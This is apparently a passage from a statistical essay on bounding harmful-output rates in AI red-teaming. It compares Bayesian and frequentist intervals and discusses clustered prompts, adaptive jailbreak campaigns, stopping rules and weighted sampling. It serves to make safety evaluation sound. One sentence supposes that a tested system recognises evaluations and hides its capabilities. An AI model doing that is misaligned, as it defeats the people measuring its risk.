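Another commenter, So8res, accepts nearly all the practical criticism. So8res holds that Bayesian probability describes how someone should reason if they could work out every logical consequence of what they know, and that people who can't should use whatever works, including frequentist tools. So8res compares the theory to the Carnot engine, an idealised heat engine that sets an upper limit on efficiency. Real engines need compromises, but engineers don't lose faith in the Carnot engine as a result. So8res also considers it a frequentist demand that a method find the right answer for every possible function, and sees no reason for a Bayesian to accept it. Another participant replies that everyone wants statistics to get close to the truth with a reasonable number of observations.

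*nostalgebraist bayes a kinda sorta masterpost* objects to the appeal to ideal reasoners. It compares the appeal to citing a proof that a method is best for people who can consult an oracle, when no oracle is available. Such a proof doesn't show which method is best without an oracle.

The comparison with engines is a fair defence of the theory, but it gives an evaluator with 200 outputs little guidance. Engineers can use Carnot's result to calculate how far a real engine falls short of the ideal. Nobody can calculate what the ideal reasoner would believe about a language model, so we can't tell how far a Beta posterior or a hierarchical model is from that belief. Developers of evaluation tools have made different choices. Luettgau and colleagues build fully Bayesian models, while *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* adopts a frequentist framework, even though it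 acknowledges that one of the intervals it recommends is evidence for Bayesian methods.

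## Whether credible intervals cover the true rate in small samples

A Bayesian rule gives an interval for every possible harmful count k, just as a frequentist rule does, so coverage can be calculated the same way for both. For 200 outputs, coverage depends heavily on the prior. At low harm rates, intervals from a uniform prior have almost the same coverage as Clopper-Pearson intervals, while a prior based on an earlier system can leave coverage below one third.

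### Adding up the counts that succeed

Coverage at a given p is the total binomial probability of the counts whose interval contains it:

coverage(p) = sum of C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k) over every k with L(k) ≤ p ≤ U(k).

Liu and Kott, in *Evaluating Alternative One-Sided Coverage Intervals for a Proportion*, use this sum to compare ten methods without any simulation.

For an upper limit, the calculation is short. The lower limit is always zero and U(k) rises with k, so the rule fails only when the count is too low. If m is the highest count whose limit is below p, then

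coverage(p) = 1 − P(X ≤ m).

With n = 200 and a true harmful fraction of 1%, the one-sided 95% upper limit from the Jeffreys prior is 0.95% if the sample contains no harmful outputs and 1.94% if it contains one. The limit therefore falls below the true fraction only when the sample contains no harmful outputs. That happens 13.4% of the time, so coverage is 86.6%, not the nominal 95%.

As the true rate p increases, coverage follows a sawtooth. Between two neighbouring upper limits, the same counts give intervals that miss p, and these counts become less likely as p rises, so coverage improves. When p passes the next limit, the interval for one more count misses it, and coverage drops abruptly. An evaluator can therefore find the worst case by checking the values of p just above each limit.

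### Three priors, 200 outputs

When none of the 200 sampled outputs is harmful, the uniform prior gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/201), or 1.479%. This is the Clopper-Pearson limit for 201 outputs instead of 200. If the true fraction is just above 1.479%, a sample with no harmful outputs has probability 0.05^(200/201), or 5.08%, so coverage is 94.92%. The shortfall from 95% grows slowly with the number of harmful outputs. For true fractions up to 5%, the lowest coverage is 94.86%, which occurs when the true fraction is just above the limit for four harmful outputs.

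The Jeffreys prior does worse because it puts so much probability near zero. Its coverage is lowest, at 85.3%, just above the upper limit it gives when a sample has no harmful outputs. At p = 0.96%, for example, 14.5% of samples have no harmful outputs and so give a limit below p, which leaves coverage at 85.5%. Coverage returns to 95% when p reaches 1.49%, then drops to 90.1% just above the limit for one harmful output. Later dips are smaller.

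The prior from the earlier system, Beta(2, 198), fails at a different true fraction. Suppose the new system's true fraction is 5%. The posterior after k harmful outputs is Beta(2 + k, 398 − k), and its upper limit reaches 5% only if k is at least 12 (k = 11 gives 4.8%). The expected count is 10, and the probability of 12 or more is 30.0%, so the upper limit is too low in 70% of samples.

Giving the old results a quarter of their weight, as Beta(0.5, 49.5), raises coverage at a true rate of 5% to 78.7%. But this discounted prior spikes at zero, as the Jeffreys prior does, and its upper limit after a sample with no harmful outputs is 0.77%. At true rates just above that limit, its coverage is 78.6%, while the full-weight prior's is 100%. An evaluator who discounts old data should therefore check coverage at low rates as well as high ones.

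The table gives the coverage of one-sided 95% upper limits at four true rates:

| Method | p = 0.5% | p = 1% | p = 2% | p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | 100% | 100% | 98.2% | 97.4% |
| Jeffreys prior | 100% | 86.6% | 91.1% | 93.8% |
| Earlier system, Beta(2, 198) | 100% | 100% | 76.5% | 30.0% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 100% | 100% | 98.2% | 97.4% |
| DKW | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The uniform-prior and Clopper-Pearson intervals have identical coverage at all four rates. Their coverage differs only when p falls in the narrow gap between their limits for the same count, such as 1.479% to 1.487% when the sample contains no harmful outputs.

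These comparisons are for low rates. When the true rate is very close to 100%, the Bayesian upper limits never cover it. With a uniform prior, the upper limit is 99.97% even if all 200 outputs are harmful, so it is always below any true rate higher than that. This hardly matters to someone trying to show that harm is rare, but any coverage figure for a Bayesian limit needs a stated range of p.

### When the prior describes the systems tested

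If the systems under test really do vary as the prior says, the average coverage of a 95% credible limit is exactly 95%, whatever the sample size. Write b(p) for the prior density and P(k) for the probability of the count k averaged over the prior. Then

average coverage = ∫ b(p) · coverage(p) dp

= sum over k of P(k) · P(p ≤ U(k), given k)

= sum over k of P(k) · 0.95 = 0.95.

The second line only changes the order of averaging, grouping the systems by the count they produced instead of by their true rate. The third line holds because the rule sets each U(k) so that 95% of the posterior probability lies below it.

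The intervals can cover the true rate only 30% of the time when the harmful fraction is 5% and still average 95% coverage over the prior. Under the Beta(2, 198) prior, only about 4 systems in 10,000 have a harmful fraction above 5%, so poor coverage for those systems barely affects the average. Average coverage drops if the prior underestimates how common such systems are. If 90% of new systems follow the prior and the other 10% have a harmful fraction of 5%, it falls to 88.5%.

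Even with a correct prior, the errors are concentrated among the systems with higher rates of harmful output. The Beta(2, 198) limit is never below 1.18%, so it can be too low only for the 32% of systems whose true rate is above that. For those systems, it is too low about 16% of the time. A developer who tests many systems might accept this, but a regulator whose main purpose is to catch the more harmful systems has reason not to, even though the developer's calculation is correct.

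The Clopper-Pearson upper limit keeps its coverage for more harmful systems, but it is looser than necessary for the rest. If systems' true rates follow the Beta(2, 198) prior, the limit is at or above the true rate at least 98.9% of the time. In exchange for this extra coverage, the limit is 4.5% instead of the Bayesian 2.6% after four harmful outputs, and 1.5% instead of 1.2% after none.

Statisticians disagree about which kind of coverage matters. Agresti and Min (2001), in *On Small-Sample Confidence Intervals for Parameters in Discrete Distributions*, describe honest coverage as the traditional requirement for a confidence interval. Cameron (2011), in *On the Estimation of Confidence Intervals for Binomial Population Proportions in Astronomy*, treats coverage averaged over a uniform spread of rates as the natural Bayesian measure and recommends the uniform-prior interval on that basis.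 Cameron's calculations cover rates from 2.5% to 97.5% and intervals at the 68.3% level, so they are of little use for judging a 95% limit when the harm rate is 1%.

*The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* reports another argument for judging intervals by their average coverage: the worst coverage usually occurs near 0 or 1, where it may be of no interest. This is reasonable for exam scores or election polls. For rare harms, the rates that matter are near zero, so the location of the worst coverage is a reason not to rely on the average.

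### Why the guaranteed limits over-cover

Clopper-Pearson coverage is 100% for every true fraction p below 1.49%, because even a sample with no harmful outputs gives an upper limit of 1.49%. Above that, coverage varies between 95% and about 99% as p passes each possible upper limit. Brown and colleagues call the method "wastefully conservative" for most practical purposes.

For upper limits, however, no better formula could remove this conservatism. If another rule gave a limit of 1.2% after a clean sample of 200 and the true fraction were 1.3%, the limit would be too low in every clean sample. Clean samples would occur 7.3% of the time, which is more than the 5% error rate that 95% coverage allows. A rule with 95% coverage must therefore give at least 1.49% after a clean sample of 200. The same argument works at every count of harmful outputs, provided that the limit never falls as the count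 rises. One-sided Clopper-Pearson limits are thus the lowest that guarantee the stated coverage, unless the evaluator adds a random number to the count.

The two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval combines two one-sided tests, each with half the error rate. Agresti and Min find that using a single two-sided test instead gives less conservative intervals, but these have drawbacks. With the shortest of them, for example, the 90% interval may extend outside the 95% interval from the same sample (*The cost of using exact confidence intervals*).

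The same paper calculates that Clopper-Pearson's coverage guarantee makes its two-sided interval wider than the Jeffreys interval by about 1/n on average, almost regardless of the true rate or the confidence level. At n = 200 this is half a percentage point, which is close to the difference in the running example, where four harmful outputs give widths of 4.49 and 4.00 points respectively. To get an expected width of 5 points, an evaluator needs about 40 more outputs with Clopper-Pearson than with Jeffreys. For one-sided limits the average difference is about half as large, but this approximation is less accurate near zero, and after a clean sample of 200 the difference is 0.53 points.

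An evaluator could try to correct the Jeffreys limit by raising its credible level above 95%. A level of about 98.6% raises the zero-count limit to the required 1.49%, but it also puts the limit after four harmful outputs at 5.1%, compared with 4.5% from Clopper-Pearson. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals* similarly finds that, for two-sided intervals with much larger samples, approximate methods generally need more data than Clopper-Pearson once they have been widened enough to achieve their stated coverage.

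DKW over-covers much more. At a true fraction of 50%, where its fixed width suits the data best, its one-sided limit still covers the true fraction 99.3% of the time at any single threshold, because the band has to hold at all thresholds together. It always covers true fractions up to 8.65%. An evaluator who needs only one threshold therefore gets a much looser limit than necessary. From 200 clean outputs, DKW gives the limit that Clopper-Pearson would give from about 33.

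### The normal approximation and Wilson's repair

The textbook interval, the sample fraction plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relies on a normal approximation. It shrinks to a single point at zero when a sample has no harmful outputs, so its coverage falls towards zero as the true fraction p approaches zero. At n = 200, its one-sided limit has 63.3% coverage when p is 0.5% and 87.6% when p is 5%.

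Coverage does not improve steadily as the sample grows. For a true rate of 0.5%, Brown and colleagues calculate that two-sided coverage climbs to 94.5% at n = 591, then drops to 79.2% at n = 592. The drop comes from samples with exactly one success, which make up about 15% of all samples. Their interval ends just above 0.5% at n = 591 but just below it at n = 592, so it no longer contains the true rate. Textbook conditions such as "np is at least 5" do not prevent such drops. Brown and colleagues show that, under that condition, the worst coverage in large samples can still be as low as 87.5%.

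Edwin Wilson's interval, from 1927, changes one thing. For each candidate value of p, it uses the standard error that the sample fraction would have if that value were true, and it keeps the values that satisfy

|k/n − p| ≤ z · √( p(1 − p) / n ).

Here z is 1.96 for a two-sided 95% interval and 1.645 for a one-sided limit. Solving for p gives the limits

( k + z²/2 ± z · √( k(n − k)/n + z²/4 ) ) / (n + z²).

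When a sample contains no harmful outputs, Wilson's upper limit is z²/(n + z²), which is 1.33% for a one-sided 95% limit at n = 200. Guaranteeing 95% coverage requires a limit of 1.49%, so when the true fraction is just above 1.33%, Wilson's limit covers it 93.2% of the time. Coverage is no lower than this for any true fraction up to 5%, which makes Wilson's limit far safer than the textbook limit and safer than the Jeffreys limit.

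Two-sided coverage can mislead readers about how safe an upper limit is. Brown and colleagues find that the coverage of the two-sided Wilson interval drops to 83.8% when the true rate p is about 0.18/n. At n = 200, p is then 0.09%, and a single harmful output pushes the lower limit above it. These errors all overstate the harm, but someone deciding whether a system is safe enough to release would worry far more about an upper limit that is too low.

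Liu and Kott warn that a two-sided interval can look accurate because errors on one side offset those on the other, so a method that works well for two-sided intervals may work badly for one-sided limits. With samples of 30, they find large drops in the coverage of one-sided Jeffreys limits when the true rate is near 0 or 1, while the coverage of Clopper-Pearson limits never falls below 95%. They prefer two methods that correct for the skewness of the binomial distribution because their coverage stays closer to 95% on average, though at extreme rates it falls to about 90% for one and 88% for the other.

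After a clean sample, the lower limit of the two-sided Jeffreys interval is slightly above zero, so the interval excludes the rates that the sample supports best. Brown and colleagues therefore set the lower limit to zero in that case. They also offer a modified version that takes its upper limit after a clean sample from Clopper-Pearson. At n = 200, the same substitution in the one-sided limit would raise its lowest coverage from 85.3% to 90.1%. The interval then no longer comes entirely from the prior, which should concern an evaluator who believes the Jeffreys prior but may not matter to one who chose it for its coverage.

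Coverage still dips at some true rates when samples are moderately large. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals* reports the lowest two-sided coverage for rates between 1% and 99%. With 250 observations, this minimum is about 88% for the Jeffreys interval and 93% for the Wilson interval. With 2,000 observations, neither minimum is above 94%.

### Simulated benchmarks with a known truth

Bowyer and colleagues (ICML 2025) tested these methods on simulated AI benchmarks. They drew 100 true success rates uniformly at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they simulated 200 benchmarks at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000. They then computed intervals at 100 confidence levels between 80% and 99.5% and counted how often each method's intervals contained the true rate.

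Bowyer and colleagues compared the normal approximation, the bootstrap, Wilson, Clopper-Pearson and the credible interval from a uniform prior. Coverage for the normal approximation and the bootstrap fell well short of the stated levels, and their intervals were wider than necessary for the coverage they achieved. Coverage for Wilson and the credible interval stayed close to the stated level at every sample size, while coverage for Clopper-Pearson was above it. They recommend Wilson or the credible interval and consider Clopper-Pearson too conservative.

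They also applied the methods to a real test with 20 questions, in which language models had to spell out strings using 26 tools, one for each letter. Some of the normal-approximation intervals extended below 0% or above 100%, and others had zero width.

However, the simulation favours the credible interval, because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the interval uses as its prior. The interval's average coverage therefore had to equal the stated level, apart from simulation noise, even with three questions. That result confirms the algebra but does not show how the interval would perform on real models, whose success or harm rates are not spread evenly from 0 to 1. The other methods did not have this advantage, so the normal approximation's failure and the Wilson interval's success are more informative.

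Bowyer and colleagues varied the true rates in further tests but kept the uniform prior for the analysis. In three of these tests, the rates clustered around 17%, 50% or 83%. The credible intervals were too wide, but the excess width shrank quickly as the number of questions grew. In other tests, the true rate was fixed at 50%, 80% or 95%. Across these tests, the credible interval generally covered the true rate at least as well as the normal approximation, and often better.

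This is good evidence that a vague prior does little harm to coverage at moderate rates. It is weaker evidence about an informed prior concentrated around the wrong rate, such as Beta(2, 198) for a system that fails 5% of the time, because the analysis always used the uniform prior. The tests also include few low failure rates. The most extreme fixed rate is equivalent to a failure rate of 5%, and only about two of 100 rates drawn uniformly would be below 2%.

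The binomial sum fills this gap. For 100 outputs and a true harmful fraction of 1%, the two-sided 95% intervals have these coverages:

| Method | Coverage | Samples where the upper limit is too low | Samples where the lower limit is too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 63.3% | 36.6% | 0.1% |
| Wilson | 92.1% | 0% | 7.9% |
| Uniform prior | 92.1% | 0% | 7.9% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 98.2% | 0% | 1.8% |

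The case against the normal approximation is therefore even stronger for rare harms than its published average coverage of 92.5% suggests. The two recommended methods also cover the true rate less than 95% of the time here, but when they miss, they overstate the harm. The case against Clopper-Pearson depends on whether excess coverage counts as an error. Bowyer and colleagues measure the distance from the stated level in either direction, so 98% counts against a method as much as 92% does. A regulator who requires coverage of at least 95% would count only the 92% as a failure.

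### Clustered questions

Some benchmarks ask several questions about one passage of text, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. Bowyer and colleagues simulated this by giving each cluster t its own success rate:

θt drawn from Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ)).

Here θ is the overall rate the evaluator wants to know, and d has the same role as M in the model of the five harm categories. When d is small, questions within a cluster tend to succeed or fail together.

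Wilson, Clopper-Pearson and the simple credible interval treat the questions as independent, and all three missed their stated coverage. A standard correction to the normal approximation also did. For each pair of questions in the same cluster, the correction adds the product of the two results' differences from the overall average. If the sample contains no harmful outputs, these differences are all zero, so the corrected interval is still a single point.

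Only a Bayesian model of the clusters had the right coverage across sample sizes. The program draws 10,000 pairs of θ and d from their priors, weights each pair by the probability of the observed cluster totals given that pair, and computes the interval from the weighted values of θ, all in a fraction of a second. Bowyer and colleagues recommend this model for clustered data and knew of no readily available frequentist method designed for such data.

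The simulation again generated its data from the model that the best-performing method assumes, including the priors on θ and d. Coverage stayed close to the stated level when the researchers changed how they drew θ, which is reassuring, but they always used a Beta distribution for differences between clusters. Harm might instead be confined to a few clusters that the evaluator never samples, and these results do not show how well the model would perform in that case.

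Bayesian methods also make it easy to compare two systems. Bowyer and colleagues suggest drawing samples from each system's posterior and counting how often one rate exceeds the other. If one system has 4 harmful outputs in 200 and another has none in 200, independent uniform priors give a 97% probability that the first has the higher harmful rate. This probability depends on accepting both priors, but a confidence interval for the difference cannot provide one.

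### The methods side by side

The table gives one-sided 95% upper limits for the running example. The coverage column shows the lowest coverage across true harmful fractions up to 5%, assuming the draws are independent and the threshold is fixed in advance.

| Method | Prior on p | Limit after 4 in 200 | Limit after 0 in 200 | Guaranteed coverage for p up to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | None | 3.63% | 0% | None (falls towards 0%) |
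| Wilson | None | 4.38% | 1.33% | 93.2% |
| Clopper-Pearson | None | 4.52% | 1.49% | 95% |
| DKW | None | 10.65% | 8.65% | 100% |
| Uniform | Beta(1, 1) | 4.50% | 1.48% | 94.9% |
| Jeffreys | Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 4.18% | 0.95% | 85.3% |
| Earlier system | Beta(2, 198) | 2.62% | 1.18% | 26% |

Clopper-Pearson and DKW also guarantee at least 95% coverage at every p above 5%, and DKW does so at every threshold. The 26% coverage for the earlier system's prior occurs when p is just above 4.8%, the limit that prior gives for 11 harmful outputs. It is the only prior in the table that greatly lowers the limit after four harmful outputs.

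## Whether red-teaming data are the independent draws both sides assume

Clopper-Pearson limits and Beta posteriors both treat the number of harmful outputs as binomial, which requires independent draws from the source the claim is about. Red-teaming data often don't meet this condition, and the frequentist and Bayesian intervals are then usually both wrong.

### Several outputs from one prompt

Suppose the evaluator in the running example writes only 20 prompts and takes 10 outputs from each. Outputs from the same prompt tend to be alike, because a prompt that has produced harm once is likely to do so again. The number of outputs per prompt is m, and the intra-cluster correlation, ρ, measures how alike outputs from the same prompt are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than outputs from different prompts, and 1 if each prompt's outputs are all harmful or all harmless.

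Each output contributes p(1 − p) to the variance of a prompt's harmful count, and each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of outputs contributes ρ · p(1 − p). The variance is therefore

m · p(1 − p) · (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Statisticians call the last factor the design effect. Dividing the sample size by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent outputs that would estimate p with the same precision. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 200 outputs have an effective sample size of about 105. With 25 outputs per prompt and the same correlation, Kaur calculates a design effect of 3.4, which makes the effective sample size 29% of the nominal one.

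Measured correlations vary widely. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. Answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, so the 2,400 answers carried about as much information as 407 independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests models on maintenance questions, with about 45 questions built from each underlying rule. Its correlation was about 0.9, which made the benchmark equivalent to about 130 independent questions. Accounting for this raised the margin of error at 75% accuracy from 1.2 points to 7.5. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that correlation had almost no effect in a collection of human preference judgments where few prompts appeared more than once.

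The design effect describes variances, which are a poor guide to counts near zero. Kaur advises against putting the effective sample size into the Clopper-Pearson formula and suggests the beta-binomial model instead. Here the prompts' harm rates follow a Beta(a, b) distribution with mean p and a + b = 1/ρ − 1. The chance that all m outputs from one prompt are harmless is

b/(a + b) · (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) · … · (b + m − 1)/(a + b + m − 1).

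Raising this to the power 20 gives the chance of a clean sample from 20 prompts. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance is 5%:

| Correlation ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Chance of a clean sample if p = 1.5% | Upper limit after a clean sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 200 | 4.9% | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 105 | 12.1% | 2.1% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 36 | 41.4% | 5.0% |
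| 1 | 10 | 20 | 73.9% | 13.9% |

At ρ = 0.1, the shortcut of using 105 as the sample size would have given an upper limit of 2.8%, which is too cautious here. But an evaluator who ignores a correlation of 0.5 and reports a limit of 1.5% will be wrong in 41% of samples when the true fraction is just above 1.5%. The uniform prior's limit, 1.48%, fails just as often.

The last row also holds without the beta-binomial model. The harmful fraction cannot exceed the share of prompts that give at least one harmful output in ten tries. If none of 20 independent prompts does so, the upper bound on that share is 13.9%.

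Clustering also undermines Ritmeester's case for a one-dimensional prior, because the probability of the count now depends on how harm varies between prompts as well as on p. The reader therefore also needs a prior on that variation, as in Bowyer and colleagues' clustered model.

The simplest remedy is to draw a fresh prompt for every output. If the prompts come from a few templates, the evaluator should treat each template as a cluster. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) recommends at least three outputs per prompt, because a single output from Llama 3.1 8B disagreed with the majority of 20 outputs for about 7.5% of prompts. Repeating prompts helps an evaluator decide which ones are dangerous, but the evaluator can estimate p more precisely from 200 outputs to 200 different prompts than from three outputs to each of 67.

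### Claude 2's two denominators

In the Claude 2 model card that Kaur cites, for example, 4 of 328 prompts were flagged. If the prompts are independent, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the share of flagged prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%.

Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, so it scored 1,640 responses. A claim about deployment needs the share of harmful responses, because users receive responses, but the card does not give the number of harmful ones. Dividing the 4 flagged prompts by the 1,640 responses would mix prompts with responses and give an interval of about 0.07% to 0.62%, which is far too low if those prompts caused harm repeatedly. According to the card, one of them disrupted the model in about half of its sampled responses.

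If Anthropic counted a prompt whenever at least one of its five responses was harmful, then between 4 and 20 responses were harmful, or 0.24% to 1.22% of the sample. Publishing the exact number of harmful responses would have removed this ambiguity.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, distinguish the success rate of a single attempt from the rate at which at least one of many attempts succeeds. The gap between the two rates widens with more attempts. If a prompt produces harm 1% of the time, 100 independent attempts will produce at least one harmful output 63% of the time. Both figures describe the same system, so a report must state which rate its interval bounds.

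### A campaign is one trial

Skilled red-teamers usually adjust each prompt after reading the previous answer, and rarely send a fixed list. Kaur argues that an expert who sends 100 probes in this way has run one trial, because each probe depends on the answers to earlier ones. An independent trial requires starting again with a different tester or random seed and no shared information.

Suppose five such campaigns of 100 probes each find no harm. Treating the probes as 500 independent draws would give an upper limit of 0.6% on the share of harmful outputs. Treating the campaigns as five independent draws gives an upper limit of 45%, but on the chance that a campaign succeeds. A Bayesian calculation with a uniform prior on that chance lowers the limit only to 39%. Treating probes as independent can also overestimate the share of harmful outputs. If a tester finds a weakness and exploits it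 in 30 of 100 probes, this does not show that 30% of outputs from any fixed source are harmful.

Five campaigns may still be good evidence if they succeed much more often against dangerous systems than against acceptable ones. In Kaur's illustration, a campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous systems and 10% of acceptable ones. One unsuccessful campaign then multiplies the odds that the system is acceptable by 9. If campaigns instead succeeded against 85% of acceptable systems, five unsuccessful ones would multiply the odds by only 7.6.

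To estimate the 90%, testers can run the campaign against a model known to have the dangerous capability. The estimate overstates the campaign's power if the system under test recognises evaluations and hides what it can do. Estimating how often the campaign succeeds against acceptable systems is even harder, so these odds rest on weaker evidence than a binomial count does.

### Stopping at a convenient moment

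A developer could also keep every draw independent but choose when to stop. Suppose the developer wants a one-sided Clopper-Pearson limit below 2% and checks it after every output. The limit drops below 2% at 149 outputs if none are harmful, at 236 if one is, and at 313 if two are.

If the true harmful fraction is exactly 2%, the developer has a 4.9% chance of stopping at 149, a 2.6% chance of stopping at 236 and a 1.8% chance of stopping at 313. These add up to a 9.3% chance of publishing a limit that is too low, nearly double the stated error rate. With an unlimited budget, the developer would be certain to publish such a limit eventually.

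The likelihood of the observed sequence, with one harmful output, is p(1 − p)^235 whether the developer planned 236 outputs or stopped there because the limit looked good. A Bayesian with a uniform prior therefore gets the same posterior in both cases, Beta(2, 236), with an upper limit just under 2%. If the prior describes the systems tested, then among the systems that lead to this report, 95% have a harmful fraction below the limit. A frequentist can accept that and still object that the procedure too often misleads a regulator about systems whose harmful fraction is 2%.

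The Bayesian position requires that the decision to stop depend only on information in the report. If the tester stops after reading a response that scored just below the threshold, the count alone no longer determines the likelihood. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, adds that the common belief that Bayes factors are unaffected by stopping rules is true only for certain priors and hypotheses.

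In *The Bayesian Analysis of Complex, High-Dimensional Models*, Ritov, Bickel and colleagues show that in a model with very many unknown means, an adversary who knows the prior can choose a stopping rule that badly biases the Bayesian's estimates. This is a greater worry for someone with a prior on the system's whole behaviour than for someone with a prior on p alone.

An evaluator can fix the sample size beforehand or use a limit that stays valid whenever sampling stops. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) explains the inequality behind such limits, proved by Jean Ville. Suppose a gambler starts with £1 and bets repeatedly against a hypothesis, at odds that are fair if the hypothesis is true. If it is true, the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches £20 is at most 1 in 20.

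For a candidate value p, let the gambler bet that the true fraction is lower, spreading the money evenly over all values q between 0 and p. After 200 clean outputs, the wealth is the average of ((1 − q)/(1 − p))^200 over those values:

(1 − (1 − p)^201) / (201 · p · (1 − p)^200).

This reaches 20 at p = 2.2%, so the evaluator can rule out all higher values with 95% confidence, no matter why testing stopped. The fixed-size limit is lower, at 1.5%, because it does not allow the evaluator to stop at any time. Spreading the bet over q works like a prior, but a poorly chosen spread loosens the limit without invalidating it.

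### Test prompts and real use

Even with a perfect random sample of test prompts, a bound on the test source implies no bound on deployment without a linking assumption, which is a premise that connects the two. Kaur shows this with an example in which outputs are harmful for only one kind of request, which makes up almost none of the test source and almost all of real use. The test will then very likely find no harm, although nearly every deployed output is harmful.

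One could assume that no kind of prompt is more than c times as common in deployment as in testing. If the system also responds to each prompt the same way in both settings, the harmful fraction in deployment is at most c times the fraction in testing. With c = 10, an upper limit of 1.5% in testing becomes 15% in deployment. A Bayesian can replace c with a prior on how the two rates relate, but the 200 test outputs contain no information about whether that prior is right.

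Kaur compared two benchmarks of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots, measuring similarity both by wording and by a neural network's representation of meaning. The average similarity among benchmark prompts was 0.18 by wording and 0.19 by meaning, compared with 0.057 and 0.055 between benchmark prompts and real queries. On separate measures of distance, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries.

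These measurements make it hard to treat the benchmarks as samples of ordinary traffic. They don't show how harm rates differ, because two prompts can use very different words and be equally dangerous. The real queries also came mostly from ordinary users, and Kaur notes that a benchmark could be far from ordinary use but close to real attacks, as its designers intend. Kaur knows of no large public collection of attack traffic that would settle this, and thinks building one would be more useful than enlarging existing benchmarks.

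An evaluator can avoid the mismatch by making a narrower claim. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, define the distributions of conversations that their intervals cover. They took 68 harmful goals concerning chemical and biological weapons or cybercrime, and wrote 100 less obviously harmful queries related to each. They then linked queries with similar meanings and specified several ways to pick a sequence of queries at random.

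One of these is an adaptive attacker. Its next query is likely to be closer to the harmful goal if the model answers and further away if it refuses. The queries within a conversation are therefore dependent, but the whole conversation counts as one draw. For every goal and method, the researchers drew 50 independent conversations and computed a Clopper-Pearson interval for the chance that at least one response was catastrophic. This treats campaigns correctly, and automation makes them easy to repeat.

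The results depended heavily on how the program chose queries. For Claude Sonnet 4 on cybercrime, the median interval was 2.8% to 20.5% when the program picked queries at random and sometimes added a jailbreak (text meant to defeat a model's safeguards). It was 19.5% to 46.7% when the program followed links between queries towards one close to the harmful goal. DeepSeek-R1 had a median interval of 72.1% to 93.5% under the first method. Each end of these ranges is a median over many goals, so the ranges are not themselves confidence intervals. The intervals for individual goals are valid for the distributions that Wang and colleagues specified, which may differ from what real attackers do.

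### Weighting by known selection probabilities

An evaluator who has access to the real source but samples some parts more heavily can correct for this exactly. Suppose a developer logs 1,000 outputs from real use, each from a different prompt, and can pay people to review about half of them. An automated filter marks half the outputs as suspicious. The developer reviews each suspicious output with probability 90% and each of the others with probability 10%.

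Suppose also that the filter is bad, so that 2% of the suspicious outputs are harmful and 10% of the others are. The true share is 6%. On average, reviewers see 9 harmful outputs among 450 suspicious ones and 5 among 50 others. The raw share in the sample is 14/500, or 2.8%. The Clopper-Pearson interval is 1.5% to 4.7% and the uniform prior gives almost the same interval, so both miss the true value.

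The Horvitz-Thompson estimator divides each harmful output by its selection probability g:

estimate = (1/N) · sum of 1/g over the harmful outputs that reviewers saw.

Here N is the number of outputs in the log. The 9 harmful outputs count as 9/0.9 = 10 and the other 5 as 5/0.1 = 50, so the estimate is 60/1,000 = 6%. The method works because a harmful output enters the sum with probability g and contributes 1/g when it does, so its average contribution is 1 whatever g is. The method requires no assumption about where the harm occurs.

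Knowing the selection probabilities removes the bias but leaves a wide interval, because each harmful output from the thinly reviewed half counts as ten. The usual normal approximation gives 1.6% to 10.4%. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees coverage even with this small sample, but its margin is 43 percentage points. Ritmeester's method for averages also applies and needs only a prior on the overall share, but it would give an even wider interval.

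An evaluator can also choose test items adaptively, as long as the selection probabilities are known. The method in *CELEUS* (2026) uses earlier results to pick the next item from a fixed pool. It weights the results so that the expected value of each new estimate, given everything seen so far, equals the pool's true average. It then applies bets like those of Ville's gambler, so the evaluator can choose both the items and the stopping time as testing proceeds.

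### The Robins-Ritov example

A Bayesian could have handled the developer's log by estimating a separate harm rate for each half. In 1997, James Robins and Ya'acov Ritov described a case without this easy solution. In it, every prompt has its own known selection probability and its own unknown harm rate, and both may vary so irregularly that nearby prompts provide little information about each other.

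Ritov and colleagues split the likelihood into two factors, one containing the harm rates of the reviewed outputs and the other containing only the selection probabilities. If the prior on harm rates doesn't depend on the selection probabilities, the second factor cancels in the posterior, so the Bayesian draws the same conclusions whether or not those probabilities are known.

They give an example in which this loses essential information. The example divides the prompts into groups so narrow that a sample rarely contains two prompts from the same group. Half the groups have a review probability of 3/4 and the other half 1/4, in no recognisable order. One system has a harm rate of 5/8 on every prompt, so its harmful fraction is 62.5%. The other system's harm rate on each prompt equals that prompt's review probability, so its harmful fraction is 50%.

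For both systems, reviewers see half of the outputs and find 5/8 of those harmful. In the second system, (3/4 · 3/4 + 1/4 · 1/4)/2 = 5/16 of all outputs are both reviewed and harmful, which is 5/8 of the reviewed half. Without the review probabilities, nobody can tell the systems apart. The Horvitz-Thompson estimate approaches 62.5% for the first and 50% for the second. A prior that first draws an overall average and then lets prompts vary around it, which worked for simple random samples, would lead to 62.5% for both.

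According to Wasserman, the Horvitz-Thompson interval shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, while a Bayesian region with correct coverage can shrink no faster than logarithmically.

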